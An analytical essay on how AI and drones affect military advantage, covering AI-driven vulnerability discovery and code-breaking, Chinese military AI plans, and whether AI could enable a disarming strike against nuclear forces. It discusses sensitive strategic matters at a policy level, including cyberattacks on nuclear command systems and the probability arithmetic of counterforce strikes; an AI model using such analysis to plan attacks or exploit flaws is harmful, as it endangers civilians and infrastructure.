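Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, thinks drones and AI are eroding America's military lead, because cheap drones let weaker countries hit distant bases and commercial AI reaches every army within months. He considers the United States and China essentially equal in AI, and argues that the first army to adopt a new tool gains more than the country that invented it. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992 the opponents' technology was on average less than three years apart, which suggests that skill in using weapons usually mattered more than having newer ones.

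The Iran war supports his claims about drones better than his claims about AI. An Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000 and can fly to a fixed target without AI. Shooting one down with a $4 million Patriot missile costs over 100 times as much. AI may help the defender, since the Merops interceptor uses it and costs about $15,000. "Parity" is also too strong a word for a gap that most estimates put at several months. Scharre himself thinks that holding back the best models and making distillation harder could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months.

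By contrast, *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* predicts that large language models could run a whole mission on board the drone, that one person could direct a swarm in ordinary language, and that the first army to use such drones in large numbers would gain a decisive advantage in firepower. The hardware is not ready for this, though better chips could change that within a few years. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models perform about 30% worse on the small computers that drones can carry, and that reasoning models are too slow to make decisions in combat. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the current state of swarming "overstated".

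Others think the lasting advantage will come from faster decisions. Cooper said AI helped American commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *The Autonomous Battlefield*, a Foreign Affairs article by the retired general David Petraeus and a co-author, argues that the first countries to change their ideas about command will win future wars. But speed is an advantage only while the enemy is slower. A side that decides in ten minutes can attack before an enemy that takes ten hours has moved. Once both take ten minutes, neither has that advantage, and each has less time to catch its own mistakes.

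An army can keep such an advantage for longer if its rival struggles to reorganise, because new software is easier to copy than a culture in which junior officers act without asking permission. This favours whichever army changes fastest, and the US Army can be slow to change. It took 12 years to replace its fitness test, according to Steckler.

### China's plans for "intelligentised" war

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect AI to change war as much as engines and computer networks did. Xi called for faster development of "intelligentised" forces in 2017, and a 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised war as on the horizon. Chinese strategists picture AI that helps commanders make decisions, large numbers of unmanned weapons, and attacks on the enemy's ability to think and communicate. The Pentagon says the PLA wants to use AI and large datasets to find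 weak points in the American system of sensors, networks and bases, and strike them from several directions at once.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and reported in 2024 that many had doubts about military AI, citing poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has few combat recordings of its own for training AI, whereas Ukraine trained the Hornet on thousands of hours of them. American forces have used AI in several campaigns, but they also have trouble with data. In 2024 an Army manager described his service's data as scattered and unlabelled.

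RAND's view of command suggests that a centralised army will waste some of AI's benefits if headquarters can't know everything that front-line units know. The PLA relies heavily on central control, and AI may appeal to its leaders as a way to direct a war without trusting junior officers.

China's strengths are its drone factories and its preparations to disrupt an opponent's AI. Its soldiers train to deceive enemy software and to strike the data infrastructure that supports it. These methods could be much cheaper than matching every American model, and they could work even if China's own models remained several months behind.

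### Which tests AI passes

Maven and self-guiding drones give different answers to the five questions about whether a military advantage is distinct from existing technology.

| Test | AI targeting, as in Maven | Self-guiding drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing forces could do it at higher cost? | Yes, with far more staff | At short range, with more drones or fibre-optic cable; at long range, with aircraft and missiles |
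| Speed and scale, or kind? | Speed and scale | Mostly scale, though cheap attacks on distant moving vehicles come close to a change in kind |
| Cheap counter? | Hiding, scattering and decoys | Decoys and smoke, but jamming works less well |
| Rival has it too? | Iran did not, but China can build something similar | Yes, Russia uses similar technology |
| Survives a nuclear deterrent? | Untested, since Iran has no nuclear weapons | No, Russia's deterrent is intact |

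AI does best on the third test. Jamming was the cheapest defence against small drones, and self-guidance has made it much less useful. On the other tests, AI in these two wars looks more like precision-guided weapons than like the atomic bomb. It lets armies do what they already do with fewer people and fewer wasted weapons, and it could give a real conventional advantage to an army that combines it with enough drones, missiles and trained units.

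That advantage doesn't depend much on having the newest model. The drones in Ukraine run small models on cheap chips, and Maven could already process more targets than American forces could hit. A war between the United States and China would be a harder test of it, because both sides would have AI and plenty of targets to hit, and each could attack the data centres that the other's largest models depend on.

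## AI in cyber operations and code-breaking

The best evidence for the race argument in 2026 came from hacking and code-breaking. AI models found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Cyber operations also don't need missiles or drone factories, so a better model can produce a military effect in fewer steps.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

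To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and then develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers did not intend. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could do both better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

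Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. In its announcement, Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, so it had an interest in making the model sound formidable.

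Outside tests mostly support the company's claims. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a clear improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, though it notes that models had already been improving rapidly. AISI also found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

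Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the fullest review. It combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had found the two models roughly equal had often compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

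Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain came mainly from fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws are serious, which saves time for the people who check them.

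### If a Chinese laboratory had been first

Anthropic warned that if a Chinese company had reached this level first, the Chinese state could have used the model against American infrastructure. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese security analyst who described China as "still sharpening our swords" while the other side set up an automatic Gatling gun. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China's military hackers have broken into more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

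American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The hackers did not need a frontier model to get in, so the advantage of AI would be getting into more networks sooner.

Sole access would probably have lasted only months. OpenAI was already finalising a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The organisations that found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview were looking for flaws to repair. But a government could have spent those months finding vulnerabilities, kept them secret, and continued to use them after its rival had a comparable model.

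The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking for the United States, reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used it for more than five years. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and a month later a group that had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it published the tool. In May, an attack called WannaCry, which American officials blamed on North Korea, used the same flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix.

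AI helps novices and governments in different ways. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that novices may soon be able to use AI to break into many unpatched systems, if they can't already. China already has plenty of people who can do that, but no country has enough experts to attack hundreds of difficult targets at once. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, all as good as the top 1%.

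Such a model would relieve only one of the constraints on cyber operations. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known attacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because experts were scarce, secrecy rules were complicated, and attackers could not confidently predict the results. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts. A government that wanted to shut down a port on the day of an invasion would still have to rely on an attack it had never fully rehearsed.

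### Repairing software faster than attackers can use it

Defenders can use the same models, and each bug they fix protects everyone who installs the update. In April 2026, Firefox's developers, who had access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025.

Getting a new model first matters most while software still contains flaws that have built up over decades. Suppose the programs a country depends on have 1,000 serious flaws and a new model can find 800 of them. If an attacker gets the model first, it can exploit those 800 flaws. If defenders get it first and repair what they find, 200 flaws remain, and an attacker that later gets the same model will find few of them. If the next model can find half of the remaining 200, an attacker that gets it first will have only 100 old flaws to exploit.

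This assumes that programmers don't keep adding new flaws. Burdette and his RAND colleagues expect AI to help here too, by writing safer code. At present an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. If AI removed most flaws before anyone used the software, defenders would gain more than attackers. According to ScienceBlog, RAND also warns that the AI systems themselves become targets. Someone who took over an AI security monitor could get free access to the whole network.

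*Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a reason to expect AI to favor attackers. The most capable AI is expensive to run, so defenders may not be able to afford to check all their software with it, while an attacker can search just one part. Suppose a network has 1,000 components and checking each one costs $10,000, so the defender has to spend $10 million to check them all. If 100 components have a usable flaw, an attacker who checks components at random will find one after about ten tries on average, for $100,000. But if safer code leaves only one flawed component, the attacker will need about 500 tries on average, for $5 million. RAND's argument and the cost argument are therefore compatible, and the outcome depends largely on how many flaws remain.

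*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that AI will not shift them all in favour of one side. This fits 2026, which Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* describes as a year of unprecedented cyberattacks and outages, but also of unprecedented patching.

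Many organisations are slow to install security updates or still use equipment that no longer receives them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* that years of buying "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit long-standing weaknesses. These unfixed weaknesses make attacks easier for everyone, including countries with less capable AI models. The particular advantage of the country with the best models comes from flaws that nobody else knows about, and it shrinks as others find them.

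### AI and the mathematics of codes

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Large quantum computers could solve some of them. Nobody has built one yet, but governments have begun preparing by moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. An AI model could weaken either kind of encryption if it found a faster way to solve the underlying problems.

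In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for post-quantum digital signatures. Halving a key strength of 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the number of steps needed to break the code by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model's work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had put it into service, so the attack gave no country a military advantage, but it showed that AI could find weaknesses that specialists had missed.

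On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the underlying mathematics. Anthropic says, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that the method beats older ones only for keys much longer than anyone uses. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms).

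Two days later the NSA issued a more pressing warning that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption now in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the American post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are keeping their methods secret.

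The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that he did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute. If so, the American advantage in chips could become an advantage in code-breaking. Yet the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

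### Reading a rival's messages

A country that secretly broke its rival's codes could read plans that satellites and faster targeting can't reveal. A satellite can photograph a fleet leaving port, but it can't read the fleet's orders for where to go and what to do if attacked. Spies and hackers can steal some of those orders, but a broken code could expose every message sent with it for as long as the rival believed the code was safe.

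Britain had this advantage in the Second World War, when it read German naval messages and steered convoys away from submarines. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a more complicated version of the Enigma coding machine, and Britain could not read their messages for about ten months. The Germans did not need to know how Britain had broken the old system to stop it from reading their messages.

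A public warning has a similar effect, because it tells everyone to change codes. On 3 December 2026, the day after the NSA's warning, Google and Mozilla said they would move away from a widely used form of encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. About 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection. Other systems will take longer. Britain aims to upgrade its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and some equipment keeps the same encryption for its working life (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

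Changing codes also can't protect messages that a rival has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb shows which messages are in danger. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years until its sender changes codes, and z the years until a rival can break the old one. Some messages are at risk if

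x + y > z.

Suppose a navy will change codes in two years and a rival will be able to break the old ones in five. A submarine design that must stay secret for 20 years is at risk, because a copy sent just before the change must stay secret until 22 years from now, and the rival could read it in five. Orders for tomorrow's patrol are safe, because they will be worthless by then. If the rival can already break the old codes, the patrol orders are exposed too.

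### How long a cyber advantage lasts

| Test | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Secretly breaking a code in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing forces could do it at higher cost? | Largely, with many more expert hackers | Only in part, with spies and hacking |
| Speed and scale, or kind? | Mostly speed and scale | Kind |
| Cheap counter? | Repairs, once defenders know of the flaw | New codes, but they don't protect messages already copied |
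| Rival has it too? | Probably within months | Unknown, though two American companies found weaknesses separately |
| Survives a nuclear deterrent? | Yes for spying; crippling a power grid would risk escalation | Yes, because the victim doesn't know |

AI comes closer to giving a distinct military advantage in cyber operations than in anything it has done in Iran or Ukraine, but the advantage lasts only for limited periods. Chinese models trail American ones in hacking by roughly half a year. Security flaws that one side has kept secret could stay useful for longer, until the other side finds and repairs them. Breaking a code could be useful for years if the side using it didn't suspect, and the old messages would keep some of their value after that.

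This evidence supports developing powerful models before rivals do more than it supports releasing them quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses because they had powerful unreleased models, and the United States could then warn its own organisations before a rival secretly exploited them. But the US government had been preparing to replace the vulnerable codes since at least 2024 because of the threat from quantum computers. Finishing that work sooner would protect American messages whichever country built the next model.

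## Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Better targeting, cheaper drones and new hacking tools could help a country win a conventional war, but a nuclear-armed enemy that is losing can still destroy its opponent's cities. In the strongest version of the race argument, the winner can dictate terms to everyone else. Neither the United States nor China could do that unless AI took away the other's ability to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, therefore think that whether AI can defeat deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first. They add that if AI did threaten deterrence, countries would take great risks to preserve it, whoever was ahead.

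Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a similar case to 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little influence over Russia on matters Moscow considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's wealth and still can't force it to do much.

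Nuclear weapons protect only what a country would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk its own cities to defend Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

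### The forces that survive an attack

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Nuclear powers spread their weapons among silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers so that some would survive such a strike.

Silos are hardened underground launch sites. An enemy knows where they are but needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Their missiles can leave within minutes, so some countries plan to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles and hide by moving. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not, because the public would not accept nuclear weapons on its highways. Submarines can stay hidden underwater for months, and one may carry as many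 as 200 warheads. Britain relies on them alone. Bombers can take off at short notice and, unlike missiles, turn back, but they are vulnerable on the ground. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and hit about 40 aircraft, including strategic bombers, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*

An attacker would have to defeat all of a country's nuclear forces at almost the same moment. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* explains that this is easier in peacetime, when most mobile launchers are in their garrisons, bombers are at their airfields and most submarines are in port. Only the few submarines at sea are then hard to find. In a crisis, the launchers disperse and more submarines put to sea. A strike is therefore most likely to work without a preceding crisis, but that is also when a president would have the least reason to order one.

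### Finding submarines

A submarine can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers mostly have to listen for it. But modern submarines make very little noise, and the sea is getting louder. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines have so much trouble detecting each other that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

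AI could combine faint signals from sonar, devices that detect how a submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up its slight wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a system that also uses satellites with lasers, which could find even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it. Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably find submarines moving slowly at great depth, which is how they try to avoid detection.

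Software that listens for a faint sound also has to balance missed submarines against false alarms. When searching a large sea, it has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound comes from a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, a system that mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 times still raises ten false alarms an hour, and something has to check each one. Better software can improve the balance, but Stefanick doubts that it can make up for quieter submarines.

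A moving submarine can also move into water that the searcher has already checked. If searchers look in random places and the total area they search, counting overlaps, is n times the size of the region, the chance of finding a given submarine is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. That is 63% when n is 1 and 95% when n is 3. Faster analysis helps only if there are enough ships, drones or satellites to do the searching.

The cheapest countermeasures are to play recordings of a submarine through loudspeakers and to keep submarines close to home. Russia and China keep theirs in nearby seas, where their own aircraft, ships and mines can threaten forces searching for them. They can also install and maintain sensors more easily there than off an enemy's coast. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to protect submarines more than it endangers them for the next 20 years and beyond.

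History gives some reason to doubt that missile submarines can stay hidden. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2014) shows that the US Navy was much better at following Soviet submarines than most outside experts believed. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American microphones on the seabed could hear them. American submarines then followed them so closely that they collided at least three times in 1970. The Soviet Union recovered mainly by building longer-range missiles that submarines could fire from near home. The United States had this advantage for years without modern AI, and the public knew little about it.

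### Tracking launchers on land

Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that an attacker would have to track every launcher in a large country at once and send their positions to weapons that could arrive before the launchers moved.

AI could narrow the search for China's mobile missile launchers, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the software. A narrower search would also let the attacker use fewer of its limited supply of nuclear warheads. In most public models of an attack on the launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be.

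The defender can make its mobile launchers harder to track by putting nets over roads, deploying dummy launchers, using tunnels and driving faster, none of which requires advanced AI. In a war, it could also shoot down some of the satellites tracking them. Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubts that a proposed American radar system could follow China's launchers continuously if China took relatively simple countermeasures.

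In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green think this failure has made people too confident that mobile missiles would survive an attack. The United States had not studied where the Iraqis would hide, the launcher crews avoided radio, and a Scud launcher weighs less than half as much as a launcher for intercontinental missiles. Israel prepared for years before attacking Iran in June 2025 and claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. That is a great improvement on 1991, but a nuclear power with two-thirds of its launchers left could destroy the attacker.

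### Blocking the order to fire

An attacker could try to stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American system for detecting attacks and sending orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Better AI doesn't help against these bunkers, because the difficulty is destroying them, not finding them.

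AI might make the most difference in hacking, which is also the area outsiders know least about. There may be a precedent, since Long and Green cite a claim that American intelligence once found a flaw that would have let the United States block orders to Soviet missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the flaw.

Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could rely on such an attack, because testing it on the real network could look like the start of a war. A successful test on a copy wouldn't show that the attack works on the real network, because nuclear powers keep the details of their networks secret. The enemy may also discover the attacker's access to the network and cut it off before the day of the attack.

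Governments can also give their orders in advance. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same situation. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, it gave local commanders the authority to fire if the General Staff did not respond, although people often describe it as a machine that would retaliate by itself. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that a delay of even a few minutes or hours could help an attacker hunt down the remaining weapons.

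### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence has to find, track and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors for use against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. If their failures are independent, four interceptors aimed at one warhead will stop it about 96% of the time. All 44 could then cover 11 warheads, with about a 63% chance of stopping all of them.

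AI could predict a warhead's path sooner, help design cheaper interceptors and tell warheads from decoys more accurately. But decoys usually cost much less than interceptors, and in space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A country can also disguise both, and can mislead a rival it knows is watching its missile tests, so that the rival trains its software on bad data.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile before it released decoys, but at any given moment most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 of them. Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 affordable. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together, 100,000 interceptors would stop about 60 missiles, or fewer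 if the missiles accelerated faster than the Hwasong-18. That could not stop a full Chinese or Russian attack, but it might stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reportedly travel thousands of miles. A country could also smuggle nuclear weapons into its enemy's ports before a war.

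### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that no launcher survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, it rises to about 90%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
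| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% requires eliminating nine of every ten remaining failures in an operation nobody can rehearse. The defender can undo some of the gain by building more launchers.

In practice, the failures would be correlated. Bad weather, a leaked plan or a new kind of camouflage could save many launchers at once. If one AI system read all the images, a single mistake could also affect every target. This correlation can raise the chance of complete success. In an extreme case, a plan might have a 99% chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 1% chance of destroying none. Each launcher would still have a 99% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives would be 99%, compared with 37% if failures were independent. However,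 there would also be a 1% chance that all 100 launchers survive and fire, whereas with independent failures even ten survivors would be extremely unlikely.

Shared failures also limit how confident an attacker can be. If there is a 10% chance that the enemy has a secret countermeasure that would save some of its launchers, the chance of complete success can't exceed 90%, however accurate the weapons are. A better AI model might find the countermeasure, but the enemy might also have designed the countermeasure to fool that model.

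How much certainty an attacker needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, V the value of success, D the damage if it fails and I the cost of acting. Striking is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we leave out the term I, a 37% chance of success makes the strike worthwhile only if winning is worth 1.7 times as much as avoiding nuclear retaliation. At 90%, winning has to be worth only a ninth as much, though a ninth of the harm of losing dozens of cities is still enormous. The paper's model of the AGI race leaves out retaliation because it assumes that the first country with AGI dominates everyone else. The leader in the model therefore has much less to fear from moving first than a real one would, unless AI had already defeated the rival's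 deterrent.

Some strategists think that a first strike need not be perfect. The US government has long planned to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By that standard, a 99% chance of destroying each launcher looks better, because if failures are independent, three or fewer launchers would survive about 98% of the time. But each survivor might carry several warheads, and most academic specialists, according to Winter-Levy, think that even a few warheads would be devastating enough to make the strike pointless. The disagreement depends on how many cities a leader would be willing to lose, which AI can't resolve.

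### Will deterrence hold?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, because an attacker has to succeed against every kind of weapon at once, while the defender only has to create doubt, often by cheap means. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe this and be confident enough in it to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI's usefulness for deception could help preserve deterrence, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

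Pimpale makes the main case against them. He argues that disarming strikes are physically possible but have so far cost too much. He thinks AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for such a strike, while its rival still paid the old prices for new silos and submarines. He also thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a leader more willing to order a strike.

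His example of the change in costs needs more than a tenfold reduction. He starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then supposes the interceptor costs only $100,000, a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would make it cost the same as the missile, and a country that had to fire several interceptors at each warhead would still spend more than the attacker.

The accounts he cites from two rocket companies also suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. He replies that the parts would become cheaper too. For example, an instrument that helps a satellite find its direction can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of materials. But some of the difference pays for physical testing, which AI can't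 replace with more reasoning.

The AI may arrive before Pimpale's mid-2030s date. He expected models to complete multi-day tasks by themselves in the early 2030s, and METR's more recent measurements suggest this will happen much sooner. But a country would still have to build satellites and interceptors and launch them into orbit. He estimates that it would need two to five years to prepare a strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. American models are several months ahead of China's, so China would have AI as good as the United States had at the start long before the United States finished preparing. China could use that AI to make its own defences cheaper. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which takes superintelligence seriously, reaches the same conclusion about China but is less optimistic about Russia, because Russia has almost no AI industry.

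The preparations would also be hard to hide. China would notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit, unless the United States disguised them as something else, such as data centres. By contrast, as Winter-Levy points out, China might not notice if American software suddenly became much better at interpreting data that the United States already collected. That is the most plausible way for AI to create a temporary advantage. But software alone can't destroy a launcher or stop a missile, so the advantage would matter most against a country whose forces were already vulnerable.

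Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could create dangerous periods like this. The risk depends on whether AI improves faster than countries can adapt. Countries can add nets and decoys quickly, but major weapons take decades. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. They doubt that countries could modify such systems fast enough to keep up with AI that finds new weaknesses. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that one discovery can't defeat them all, although they admit that this could start an arms race.

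### China's weaker deterrent

Even without AI, China has fewer reliable ways to retaliate than Russia or the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) reported that some Western scholars thought the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike, and that some Chinese strategists agreed.

China has since expanded its arsenal very quickly, and CSIS expects it to have about 350 new silos by the 2030s. But their positions are public, because independent researchers found them in commercial satellite images. Using a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, CSIS estimated that China should expect to lose every silo in an American attack today, and that only two or three silo-based missiles would survive one in 2035. China could avoid these losses by launching its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, but it had only three early-warning satellites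 when CSIS made the estimate.

China has six Type 094 missile submarines and keeps one on patrol. CSIS describes them as far noisier than American and Russian ones. In wartime they would probably have to stay in protected waters near China, and their missiles can't reach most of the United States from there. But the evidence about noise is mixed. Stefanick cites Chinese claims that early versions were about as quiet as an older class of American attack submarine. Stefanick also cites a retired US Navy intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the submarines were "not so loud" that the United States could be sure of finding them in a crisis.

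That leaves China's mobile launchers as its best protection. In peacetime most of them are in known garrisons, and few would survive an American attack. CSIS estimates that if China had already dispersed them, up to 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads, might survive an attack in the 2030s. Each warhead would have a yield of 425 kilotons, roughly 28 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

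The silos also protect China by using up American warheads. Suppose the United States had 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit in its New START treaty with Russia, and kept half in reserve to deter Russia. Aiming two at each of 350 silos would take 700 of the other 775, leaving 75 for all of China's other launchers, submarines and bombers. Better AI would not increase the number of warheads available. Conventional missiles could hit some of the targets instead, but CSIS points out that they lack the range to reach silos deep inside China and that a war might already have used up many of them.

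AI could still make a difference to the last 30 warheads. If the United States fired its 44 interceptors at them, about ten would get through on average. Firing seven interceptors at each warhead, or 210 in all, would give about an 89% chance of stopping every one, if failures were independent and there were no decoys. That is less than five times as many as the United States has today. But if each warhead came with ten decoys that looked the same, the United States would need 2,310 interceptors for the same chance. Software that could reliably pick out the decoys would cut that number back to 210. Software that found half of the surviving launchers before they fired would also halve the number of warheads to stop.

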